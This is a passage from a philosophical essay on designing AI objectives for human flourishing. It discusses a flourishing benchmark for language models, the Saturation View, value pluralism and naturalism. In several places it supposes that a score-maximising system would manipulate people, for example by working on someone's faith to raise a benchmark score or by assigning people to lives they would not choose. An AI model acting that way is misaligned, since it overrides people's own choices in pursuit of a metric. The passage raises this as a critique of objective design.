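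The history of this list shows how much a designer has to decide. Five of the dimensions come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Its director, Tyler VanderWeele, chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake. He added financial stability to a longer version of the measure because it helps people keep flourishing. He left out religious community, which he regarded as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. The benchmark's designers added faith as the seventh dimension, citing the importance of spiritual life to millions of people and research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

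The original version had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had a correct answer, and many of these came from existing tests of subjects such as nutrition and philosophy. The rest asked for advice in the model's own words, for example on what to do after a colleague makes a prejudiced remark. Other language models, each acting as an expert in one dimension, marked the written answers against a list of criteria.

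Each dimension has three component scores. One is the percentage of factual questions that the model gets right, and another is the average mark for written answers on that dimension. The third covers answers to questions about other dimensions, where the judge considers them relevant. If a model answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with the family, for instance, the relationships judge marks that answer too. The score for a dimension, $s_d$, is the geometric mean of its three components, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

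$$S = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_7\right)^{1/7}$$

Hilliard and colleagues chose this rule so that strong results in one area could not hide weak results in another. Of the 28 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, although it scored only 43 on faith. The models averaged 60 overall, 81 for finances and 35 for faith. None reached the researchers' target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

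Later editions kept the seven dimensions and the geometric mean but changed the questions. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how a review panel's findings led the team to cut the set to 807 questions and rebalance it. They also added a second way of marking the same questions, in which the judges are Christian experts who reward biblical grounding and theological coherence. Under this marking, twenty models scored about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith.

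Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models. The leaders scored 83 or 84 on the general version. Part of the rise from 72 may be due to the new questions, so it is not a clean measure of progress. The average scores under the two kinds of marking were:

| Dimension | General marking | Christian marking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 81 | 75 | 6 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | 9 |
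| Character | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Faith | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The two accounts of flourishing agree fairly well about health and much less about happiness, meaning and faith. This fits the claim that theories agree most about goods that serve many goals, but it is weak evidence because the Christian judges also mark an answer down for leaving out Christian language and ideas, even where both accounts would recommend the same action. Skytland and colleagues present the scores as measures of fit with a chosen framework and do not claim that they measure absolute correctness.

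The benchmark scores models' answers, not how people's lives go. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), one detailed answer about treatments for chronic foot pain received 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish as a result of a model's advice. But they also want developers to use wellbeing objectives in training as well as testing, and models would then learn to raise their scores on a measure of this kind.

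If someone applied the same formula to lives, it could produce severe exclusion in ranking. Suppose a lorry driver with no religious belief or spiritual practice scores 90 on six dimensions and 1 on faith. His ordinary average is 77.3, but his geometric mean is 47.3, so he ranks below a person who scores 48 on everything. If his faith score were 0, his overall score would also be 0, the same as that of someone with nothing good in their life.

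The formula would also give a maximiser strange priorities. Raising the driver's faith score from 1 to 2 would lift his total to 52.2, while leaving it at 1 and making his health, friendships and everything else perfect would lift his total only to 51.8. A system that could influence his beliefs would therefore start with his faith. Removing faith from the list would protect him from this, but the nun would then get no direct credit for what she cares about most.

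The geometric mean is a reasonable way to score a general adviser, since good financial advice does not make up for dangerous medical advice. But people often do well by specialising. On the earlier objective list with equal weights, the scholar (9, 3, 6) and the publican (3, 9, 6) tied for the highest score. Under a geometric mean they score 5.45 each, and the only way to reach the maximum of 6 with 18 points is to have exactly 6 points of each good.

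## Making variety part of what is maximised

A designer who wants to keep the nuns and still maximise could change what the system maximises, so that a world scores higher when the good lives in it differ from one another. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Saturation View, which MacAskill worked out with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and set out in the Forethought draft of April 2026. Plato and Leibniz, among others, already held that a perfectly good God would want many kinds of worthwhile being to exist, not just the best kind. MacAskill and Tarsney turn that idea into a formula for comparing worlds.

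### How the view works

The view starts with a space of *types*, the possible kinds of experience or life. Experiences might differ in emotional quality, complexity and what they are about. The amount of wellbeing is not part of the type, so two nuns can live lives of the same type even if one is much happier than the other.

The next step is to measure how similar lives are, which works like measuring distance on a map. A nun's life would be close to a monk's and far from a travelling salesman's. Each life counts at its own point on the map and usually counts less at the points around it.

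Finally, value at any point grows more slowly as wellbeing accumulates there, and approaches but never reaches a ceiling. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel under thousands of tiny lamps. A new life sends current to the lamps near its own colour, but lamps that are already bright hardly get brighter. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for suffering.

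The draft illustrates this with a map of nine cells. Each life spreads its wellbeing over its own cell and the adjoining ones, and a cell with $x$ units of wellbeing is worth $x/(x+1)$. One unit makes a cell worth 0.5 and three units make it worth 0.75, but no amount brings it to 1. Copies of a single life can add wellbeing to at most six cells, so a world containing only those copies is worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

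In the full version, the value of a world is

$$V = \int_T C(s)\,\Big[\varphi\big(I^{+}(s)\big) - \varphi\big(I^{-}(s)\big)\Big]\,d\mu(s)$$

$$I^{+}(s) = \sum_{i:\,u_i>0} f(u_i)\;\kappa\!\left(\frac{d(t_i,s)}{R(u_i)}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is the space of types, and $s$ is one point in it.
- $t_i$ is the type of the $i$-th life or experience, and $u_i$ is its wellbeing.
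- $f$ converts wellbeing into intensity, the "current" in the analogy. In the simplest version, $f(u) = u$.
- $d(t_i,s)$ is the distance between the type and the point $s$, and $R(u_i)$ is how far the life's contribution reaches. Lives with more wellbeing can reach further.
- $\kappa$ is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of that reach.
- $I^{+}(s)$ is the total intensity at $s$ from everything with positive wellbeing. $I^{-}(s)$ is the same total for everything with negative wellbeing.
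- $\varphi$ turns intensity into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1, and flattens as it rises.
- $C(s)$ is the most value that the point $s$ can contribute, and $\mu$ measures the size of each region of the map.

The integral adds up the brightness of the whole map. The total of $C$ over the map is finite, so there is a limit to how good a world can be.

### The 100 people again

A much cruder rule shows how this changes the evaluation of the population of contemplatives, family people and explorers. The rule adds up the wellbeing in each kind of life, takes the square root of each total, and adds the square roots. It is crude because it treats the kinds as completely distinct. It also uses a square root, which grows more and more slowly from the start but has no upper limit.

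The world of 100 explorers has 1,000 points of wellbeing in one kind of life, so it scores $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. The varied world scores higher, at $\sqrt{306} + \sqrt{297} + \sqrt{330} \approx 52.9$, despite having 67 fewer points of wellbeing.

But suppose the designers count contemplative and family lives as a single kind, "settled" lives. The same varied world now scores $\sqrt{603} + \sqrt{330} \approx 42.7$, although nothing about the people has changed. If the system can shape temperaments, its best plan is now 47 settled people and 53 explorers. Both settled lives score 9, so the total would be the same even if none of the 47 were contemplatives.

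A finer classification can reverse the ranking. If the designers divide exploring into ten kinds but leave the other two undivided, 100 explorers spread evenly over the ten kinds score 100. The original mixture, with its 33 explorers also spread evenly over the ten kinds, scores about 92. Much of the result therefore depends on the measure of similarity, which designers have to choose before the system can compare any worlds.

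MacAskill's own version would not protect the nuns in a population of this size. According to Forethought's summary, the view behaves like the total view at small scales. The curve $\varphi$ stays almost straight until the number of similar lives becomes very large. In MacAskill's example, it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling. With 100 people, or with eight billion, the uniform world would still score higher, by a ratio of about 1,000 to 933. For the ranking to change, repetition would have to reduce the uniform world's value by about 7 per cent relative to the varied world's.

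He has good reasons for keeping the curve nearly straight. One reader of Forethought's newsletter has an identical twin whose life is very like his own, and asks whether that gives him less moral worth than other people. Others object that the value of helping someone today should not depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived, or on what aliens are doing in a distant galaxy. With a nearly straight curve, these effects are negligible, but a curve that bends early enough to save the convents also makes the twin's wellbeing count for less.

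### Whether variety is good in itself

MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than any felt so far, and another that would take the same resources to produce but be very slightly better. He thinks something is lost if the world endlessly repeats the second moment and the first never happens. He also points out that reaching the South Pole for the first time seems to matter more than reaching it for the thousandth.

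Many of his readers think variety matters only as a means. Varied societies are better at learning and at correcting mistakes, and people enjoy novelty, but these benefits already show up in people's wellbeing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Forethought's summary describes counting variety separately as double-counting. If we stipulate that people in a uniform world are just as well off as people in a varied one, we have already allowed for any harm that uniformity does to them.

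MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful and is a sensible hedge when we don't know what is valuable, but he still finds the uniform world worse after allowing for both. His example can't settle whether variety has value beyond these uses, because people who had learned to value novelty for its benefits would probably feel the same loss. Another commenter on the forum replaces the wonderful moment with torture, and sees no reason to alternate the worst possible torture with a slightly milder one when the milder one could be repeated. If variety were good even among bad things, there would be some reason to alternate. MacAskill can restrict his claim to good things, but he then needs to explain why variety matters only among them.

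Some people don't share the intuition. Elliott Thornley finds Homogeneity obviously better because nobody gains from a move to Variety. He cites Nick Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. In his replies to readers of the Forethought draft, MacAskill accepts that the view probably won't persuade people who start from there, but he points out that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what they do for someone's wellbeing. He is right, but a reader who thinks that everything good must be good for somebody will readily reject those values too.

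MacAskill's other reply is that most people, given an extremely long life, would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the single best one, even if they could never get bored. He argues that the same preference should apply across lives, because utilitarians hold that the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental.

One commenter on *The Saturation View some responses*, a copy of these replies on the forum LessWrong, finds the analogy weak because we judge a single life as a whole much more than we do a collection of lives. The two cases also differ in who benefits. Someone who gives up her best moment for a richer life gets to live that life, but a contemplative whom the system keeps at 9 for the sake of variety gets nothing in return.

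### Who draws the map

MacAskill acknowledges that types and distances need not correspond to anything independent of the theory. He is content to treat them "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others.

MacAskill assumes that lives barely worth living can light only a limited part of the map. He does this to avoid what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the assumption an ad hoc patch, because lives barely worth living might come in more varieties than excellent ones.

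MacAskill has two defences of the assumption. First, the map should record only variety worth having, and our judgement about the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence of which variety that is. Second, some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form, while few seem to exist *only* in a barely good form. The second defence gives an independent reason for the assumption, but MacAskill grants that it is weaker for whole lives. A life of great joy and great misery can be very unusual and still be barely worth living overall.

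This problem is not unique to the Saturation View, since most ethical theories are fitted to their authors' judgements to some extent. It becomes more serious when a system applies one person's map to everyone else's lives. A designer who knew little about convents could easily have merged the two settled lives in the example, and the nuns would have had no chance to object.

The Cosmos Institute trains and funds people building AI for human flourishing. Its essay *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea that a theorist should rank possible futures at all. The essay agrees that a future of varied lives is better than one of copies, but its reason is that variety allows people to discover what is worth caring about. Like Mill, it sees variety as a by-product of people developing freely. A theorist who ranks possible futures has to make assumptions about what people will discover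 and come to value before they have lived.

A map with three kinds of life, for example, has no place for a fourth that somebody invents later. The system would have to classify the new life as that of a contemplative, a parent or an explorer until its designers redrew the map. A continuous map would not need fixed categories, but someone would still have to decide how far the new life was from the old ones.

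Defenders of the Saturation View can reply that the Cosmos Institute also compares futures, since it says that some are much better than others. They can add, as MacAskill notes in the forum version of Forethought's summary, that axiology does not settle what anyone ought to do unless consequentialism is true. This is a good defence of a philosophical theory, but it doesn't help a system instructed to maximise $V$, because that system would use the ranking of outcomes to decide what to do.

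### Suffering

Bad lives are a harder problem for the view than good ones. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can be but there is a limit to how good things can be, a large enough amount of possible suffering outweighs the best achievable future, however unlikely the suffering is. A system maximising expected value would then prioritise reducing tiny risks of the worst outcomes, even if that meant giving up a nearly certain utopia.

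A ceiling on suffering leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose we use the square-root rule, and 100 people are already being tortured in the same way, each with a wellbeing of −9. Together they subtract $\sqrt{900} = 30$ from the score. One more victim raises that to 30.15, so the extra person's torture lowers the score by only 0.15, whereas the first victim's lowered it by 3. A new kind of life with a wellbeing of just 0.04 would add 0.2. Under this rule, it would therefore be better to torture the extra person in order to create a life barely worth living.

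MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats very bad worlds. He replies that any theory with a limit on badness has similar results when combined with maximising expected value. He would also set the limit so high that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-identical victims. That makes the problem rarer, but an extra victim's torture is just as bad for her however many others have suffered the same way.

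MacAskill is weakly inclined to think that a variety of tortures is worse than one torture repeated, but he would allow a version of the view in which all suffering counts as a single type. That version avoids giving extra weight to varied torture. But if suffering also has a ceiling, it widens the problem of added suffering counting for little, because every kind of suffering would reduce the weight of every other kind.

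### Varied experiences and a choice of lives

The formula can count either whole lives or separate experiences. MacAskill leans towards experiences, partly because counting lives would favour people who live unusually. For example, suppose a population has 96 explorers and 4 contemplatives. Under the square-root rule, giving a contemplative one extra point of wellbeing raises the score about five times as much as giving one to an explorer, even if the explorer is worse off.

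Counting experiences removes that bias, but it also removes much of the protection for different lives. Suppose the system can produce 100 identical all-rounders, each of whom gets 3.2 points from contemplation, 3.2 from family life and 3.2 from exploring. Each kind of experience then totals 320 points, and the score is $3\sqrt{320} \approx 53.7$, which is higher than the original mixture's 52.9 even though nobody devotes her life to a single kind of experience.

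MacAskill could add the experience of lifelong commitment to the map as a separate type. The reader of Forethought's newsletter who imagined copying one very rich life sees a problem with adding types this way. That life may already cover everything important if the map is coarse. If the map is very fine, every lopsided life adds something new, but maximising then risks becoming a matter of collecting permutations for the sake of novelty.

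If the formula counts whole lives instead, the system has a reason to put people in lives that don't suit them. Suppose all 100 people have a fixed exploratory temperament. A system that maximised only wellbeing would have them all explore, giving a total wellbeing of 1,000 and a score of 31.6 under the square-root rule. The highest-scoring plan under that rule moves 27 of them to contemplative lives and another 27 to family lives, where each has a wellbeing of 6 instead of 10. This raises the score to 46.9 but lowers total wellbeing to 784.

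On this view, lives that no existing person wants can also have value. MacAskill says that even a future full of joyful and highly diverse human lives might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if it contained no "inhuman, AI or alien-ish forms of life". A system maximising $V$ would have a reason to create such beings even if nobody wanted them.

He also describes a more attractive possibility, in which variety is a *moral public good*. Everyone might choose the same best kind of life for themselves but prefer a world that also contained other kinds. They could then agree that different groups will live differently. But this works only if people want variety, and a theory that counts people's desires about the world could count that desire without separately rewarding variety.

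The Saturation View also does not fix exclusion in ranking, because it takes levels of wellbeing as its input. If the theory of wellbeing gives a nun's life a score of zero, her life adds nothing to the map, however unusual it is.

Even with correct scores, variety is different from having many good lives to choose from. Suppose the convents stay open, young people learn about all three kinds of life, and all 100 explorers freely choose to explore. Nobody is shut out of a good life, but the score is only 31.6. If the system instead assigns 54 of them to other lives, the score is 46.9, even if none of the 54 may leave. The score depends only on which lives people lead, not on whether they could have led different ones.

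## When goods have no common scale

The Saturation View rewards variety, but it still gives every world a single score. Value pluralists object to an earlier step, turning a life into a number. They hold that there are several basic kinds of good, such as achievement and love, and many add that no common scale measures them all. If they are right, the nun needs no bonus for being unusual, but the designers do have to give up the idea that her life has an exact score that another life could beat by a tenth of a point.

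### Goods that compete

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." He thought the idea of a perfect whole containing every good was incoherent, not just unattainable. He gives examples in a text reprinted in *The Great Ideas* (2022). Justice is not fully compatible with mercy, or spontaneity with careful planning. Knowledge can conflict with happiness, since learning that they have an incurable disease makes a person neither happier nor freer.

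Berlin feared people who champion one value and trample on the rest, as he thought the tyrants of the twentieth century had done. But he also thought that human values fall within a common human horizon, so not just anything can count as good.

A maximiser can accept that goods conflict. On the objective list with a limit of 18 points, people had to give up some friendship to get more knowledge, but every mixture still had an exact score. Berlin makes the stronger claim that a choice between goods may bring "an irreparable loss". A pianist who gives up concerts to look after her sick father may be right to do so, but her time with him does not replace the music. Regret of this kind does little on its own to show that goods have no common scale, because people can also regret missing one holiday when they chose a better one. Pluralists need an argument about how options rank.

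### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between two equally successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents the case, neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either.

The argument for this judgement goes back to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a lawyer and a philosopher, but it works in the same way for the clarinettist:

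1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. The same law career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original law career.
3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the music career.
4. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because, if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. If two bags of flour weigh the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier than the other. But adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary does not seem to make that career better than the other.

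Raz called such options incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that others use that word for two things when no single cardinal scale can measure both, even if one is clearly better. Calling the two careers *unranked* is less confusing.

Unranked lives are a problem for any formula that gives each life a number, because one of any two real numbers is larger unless they are equal. Using $w$ to assign numbers to the lawyer's life and the clarinettist's therefore assumes that one life is better or that they are equally good. Chang points out that the utility functions of economics rest on the same assumption.

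Raz took unranked options to be incomparable. Chang thinks that many of them are comparable, and offers a second argument for this. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked for creativity. Imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, with each sculptor slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang argues that one such small difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

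Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares Chang's argument to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson argues that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's reasoning most plausibly fails in the same way, and that if it is precise, her argument is either circular or has no force against her opponents.

Chang cares whether the two careers are on a par or incomparable because she thinks people can justify a choice only between comparable options. The distinction matters less to whether a maximiser would exclude good lives. Either way, neither career is better, so a theory that scores one higher is wrong.

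### Two goods and a range of weights

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying home to care for his mother. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, discusses why neither choice may be better. Even if fighting were better for the student's honour by a precise amount, and staying better for love by a precise amount, there could be no precise amount by which honour matters more or less than love.

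An invented example with two goods, achievement and attachment (close relationships), shows what this means for a maximiser. Life A belongs to a chemist who does important work and has few close ties. Life B belongs to a man with an undemanding job and a large, devoted family, and life C to someone who has only a moderate amount of either good. If $\alpha$ is the weight on achievement, the score of a life is

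$$\alpha \times \text{achievement} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{attachment}$$

Suppose any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, and nothing about the two goods favours one weight in this range over another.

| Life | Achievement | Attachment | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.51 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.55 | 6.00 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
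| C | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A and B each score between 5 and 6, and which scores higher depends on the weight. No available life beats either at every acceptable weight, so both are *undominated*. C always scores 4, which is lower than both A and B at every acceptable weight. A pluralist can therefore say that C is a worse life than A or B without having to rank A against B.

The example also reproduces the small-improvement argument. If the chemist's achievement rises from 8 to 8.1, her life scores higher than before at every weight, but at a weight of 0.4 it still scores 5.04 against 6 for B. Her life would score higher than B at every acceptable weight only if her achievement rose above 10.5.

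Suppose the designers need one number for their formula and settle on 0.51. A then scores 5.55 and B scores 5.45. If the two lives would go equally well for everybody, a maximiser choosing for a million people chooses A for all of them. It would have chosen B for all of them if the designers had settled on 0.49.

Pluralists conclude that a complete ranking adds precision that the goods lack, and that this added precision excludes B. The exclusion is at first only in the ranking, but it carries over to the outcome when the system acts on the score.

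Averaging the acceptable weights does not solve the problem. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 averages 0.5, which happens to give a tie, but a range from 0.4 to 0.62 would average 0.51, and everyone would get A again.

Nobody can say exactly where the range of acceptable weights begins and ends, so a critic could rightly object that the pluralist has replaced one arbitrary number with two. But the exact limits affect the result much less than the exact value of a single fixed weight, since moving that weight from 0.51 to 0.49 changes a million lives. Whether the range is 0.35 to 0.65 or 0.45 to 0.55, A and B stay undominated and both dominate C. C would become undominated only if the range stretched from 0.2 or lower to 0.8 or higher.

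The lack of a common scale does not protect variety by itself. Nebel points out that some goods have no common cardinal scale but still allow a complete ranking. One good may be *lexically superior* to another, so that some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Suppose any gain in attachment outweighs any loss of achievement. The two goods then have no exchange rate, but the ranking is complete, with B first, C second and A last. A system that followed this ranking would give everyone B, and would prefer C's modest life to the chemist's. Variety is safe from this kind of exclusion only if some good lives are unranked.

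Training a language model can raise the same problem on a small scale. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post, discusses Chang's definitions in the context of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose 51 per cent of raters choose an answer that recommends law and 49 per cent choose one that recommends music. In a common version of the method, the first answer gets a slightly higher score, even if most raters thought neither career was better and chose only because they had to. Training the model further to raise its score pushes it towards recommending law.

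### A best option and an unbeaten one

When A and B are unranked, there is no best life for a system to find. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that people can choose rationally without one. He distinguishes *optimal* options from *maximal* ones. Let $x \succeq y$ mean that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $x \succ y$ that $x$ is better. Then, among the available options $S$:

- $x$ is optimal if $x \succeq y$ for every $y$ in $S$.
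- $x$ is maximal if there is no $y$ in $S$ such that $y \succ x$.

Every optimal option is maximal, but the reverse need not hold. Sen's maximal options correspond to the undominated lives in the example. The word "maximal" is confusing here, because a system that maximises a score searches for an optimal option.

Sen illustrates the difference with Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent only one of two atrocities: the total destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, with no deaths, or the murder of 1,000 people elsewhere. Ashraf may think about this as carefully as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two outcomes. He can, however, rank both above the destruction of all of Iraq, and he has good reason to choose either over that. Sen insists that this incomplete ranking is the conclusion of Ashraf's reasoning and not a result of laziness.

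Sometimes a ranking is incomplete only because the reasoning is unfinished. Sen mentions Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One stack may well have been better, but the ass should have eaten from either. Sen (1997) had already noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

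A designer could follow Sen by telling the system to reject every dominated option and giving it no single weight. In the example, that system would reject C and keep both A and B. The instruction would be useful, though incomplete. In Sen's own example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree on abolishing slavery, even though Smith would probably have given markets a larger role in a society without slavery than Wollstonecraft would have liked. Similarly, someone who weights achievement at 0.4 and someone who weights it at 0.6 can agree to help people out of lives like C. Sen's approach leaves open how to choose between A and B, so a system could follow it and still give everybody A.

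### Whether people's trade-offs supply a scale

One reply to the pluralists is that people often compare these goods. A nurse turns down a promotion because she would miss her children's bedtimes, but she might accept missing them for a job she had always wanted. If people can trade achievement against attachment, perhaps their choices show how much each is worth.

Pluralists can accept most of this. If the acceptable weights for attachment and achievement range from 0.4 to 0.6, giving up one point of attachment for two of achievement improves a life at every acceptable weight. A one-for-one trade improves it at some weights and makes it worse at others. Someone who always accepts the first trade and sometimes accepts the second is behaving as we would expect if the goods had only a rough exchange rate.

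People also refuse some trades altogether. Raz noted that most people would be indignant at the suggestion that they exchange a friend for money, and took this as a sign that the two are incommensurable. Chang disputes this in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. Someone who thinks a friend is worth more than any sum of money would also refuse, and that person has compared the two. So refusals and ordinary trade-offs are both poor evidence about whether pluralism is true.

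Trade-offs would restore the maximiser's case if they revealed an exact rate and that rate settled what was good for the person. The rate might still differ between people. If Maria's weight on achievement is 0.55 and Tom's is 0.45, life A scores 5.75 for Maria and 5.25 for Tom, while life B scores 5.25 for Maria and 5.75 for Tom. A maximiser would then keep both kinds of life, as it did when temperaments were fixed. This reply therefore supports maximising with each person's own weight, but not with a weight of 0.51 for everybody.

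### Ignorance and vagueness

Alternatively, one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we can't tell which. Comparing very different lives is difficult, so the feeling that neither is better may only reflect uncertainty. If so, the maximiser's argument still holds, because there is a correct weight and a system should use its best estimate of it. If the true weight is 0.45 and the system uses 0.51, everyone gets a life worth 5.25 when they could have had one worth 5.75. But that would be an ordinary factual mistake, and better evidence could correct it.

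Chang first answers that ignorance can't explain every case. A person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. She seems to know all the relevant facts. The argument is convincing for drinks, but people have much less authority on which career would be better for them over forty years.

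She also imagines an appointments committee that studies the work of two philosophers, gathers opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, so it isn't just failing to see a difference. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking has to explain why careful people keep wrongly concluding that there isn't one.

Chang's most general answer does not rely on judging any particular pair. She imagines a law career that pays so badly that it is worse than the music career, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until it is better. If one career must always be better, or the two exactly equal, then at some point a change of no more than a dollar takes the law career from worse to better. Chang finds it implausible that so small a change could do this between such different careers, and so do I. But someone convinced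 that there are hidden rankings can accept that such a dollar exists and that nobody will ever find it.

A third explanation for unranked options is that "better" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the law career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang replies that we may settle a vague case arbitrarily when nothing depends on it. If Jack has to put borderline Herbert in the "bald" or "not bald" pile, he may toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Chang adds that it is inappropriate to settle a case like that by arbitrarily adopting one weighting of the relevant considerations.

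If Chang is right, the designers may not simply stipulate 0.51. If she is wrong and the case is one of vagueness, they may stipulate 0.51 or, equally, 0.49. The maximiser could then permissibly choose A, but would have no reason from vagueness to think B is worse. The stipulation would still need a defence, because so much depends on it. Chang notes that the definition of "bald" would be open to argument if people's taxes depended on it.

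### Whether the virtues conflict

Micah Lott, in *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?*, also challenges Berlin by defending the *harmony thesis*, which holds that all the human virtues can fit together in a single life. Berlin denied this, as did the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that evolution had left human beings "to some degree a mess". Lott follows Philippa Foot, who revived Aristotle's idea that human beings should have the virtues somewhat as tigers should have four legs. On this view, a person without justice lacks something a human being should have. Lott argues that a standard for what members of a species should have cannot conflict with itself, so Foot's approach requires the virtues to be compatible.

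Lott grants that nobody has time to develop every human ability. Someone who spends years developing a painter's imagination can't spend those same years developing a chemist's analytical skill. But he classes these as skills, not virtues, and a person who cannot paint is not a defective human being. People can have virtues such as patience in almost any life, although an astronaut and a father show patience in different ways.

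A harder case is a talented young writer in a poor village whose parents are seriously ill and whose sister is disabled. He can leave to develop his mind or stay to look after them. Lott accepts that either choice brings a loss, but blames the circumstances. A wolf that has to bite off its leg to escape a trap also suffers an unavoidable loss, but this doesn't show that wolves are badly designed.

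Lott then considers people who admire both Napoleon's will to power and cooperativeness, which seems to be its opposite. His argument depends on defining a virtue as what is necessary and sufficient for acting well in some part of life. If either trait is enough for acting well, then neither is necessary, and the real virtue is to have one or the other. If each trait makes a person good in one way and bad in another, then neither is enough, so neither is a virtue. Lott admits that he cannot refute someone who rejects this definition, and he calls his defence of harmony partial.

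Even a complete defence would not give the maximiser a single best life. The chemist in life A and the family man in life B could both be just, patient and brave. Their lives differ mainly in how they spend their time, and Lott agrees that pursuing one path through life leaves less room for others.

If a life D scored 8 for both achievement and attachment, it would score 8 at every weight and beat both A and B, so the maximiser would have a best option. A planner could sometimes make such a life possible. If someone paid for the care of the young writer's family, he might be able to study and still be a good son and brother. Lott observes that it matters politically whether hard choices come from human nature or from arrangements that a society could change. So before ranking A against B, designers should check whether better support would make a life like D possible. Some conflicts would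 remain even with better support. The chemist, for example, cannot spend the same evening in the laboratory and at home.

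## The case for bounding the objective by human nature

In the example of the chemist and the family man, any weight on achievement from 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable, with no explanation of why the range stopped there. At a weight of 1, close relationships count for nothing, so the best life would be constant achievement without friends. A value pluralist who wants to call that life bad needs a reason for the limit, and naturalists look for that reason in human nature.

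### Between one best life and no limits

Moderate naturalism starts from facts about human beings that hold in every society, for example that people need sleep and company, and that children depend on adults for many years. These facts make some ways of living bad for anyone, but they leave open many ways of living well and do not make any one of them the best.

A moderate naturalist thinks that facts about human nature rule out some of the lives people could lead but still allow many kinds. *Strong naturalism* is the view that human nature fixes one best kind of life. Aristotle held roughly this view when he ranked contemplation highest. A relativist thinks that human nature rules out nothing, and that only the standards of a society or a person can make a life good or bad.

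A moderate naturalist may still rank some of the lives in $B$. Kraut's judgement that the botanist lives better than the grass-counter is compatible with the thesis, as long as the botanist does not also live better than someone in a convent, someone with a large family and everyone else.

Most philosophers who accept the thesis use other names for it, some of them confusing. "Moral naturalism" sounds close, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), it usually means the view that moral facts are natural facts. Someone can accept that human nature sets limits without taking a side on that. "Relativism" also has a milder meaning than the one above. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines metaethical relativism as the doctrine that "there is no single true or most justified morality". A person can believe this and still think, as Wong does, that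 human nature rules out a great many moralities.

### Wong's limits on moralities

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, calls his view *pluralistic relativism*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book *Natural Moralities* summarises this view as the claim that several moralities are true, within universal limits set by human nature and circumstances.

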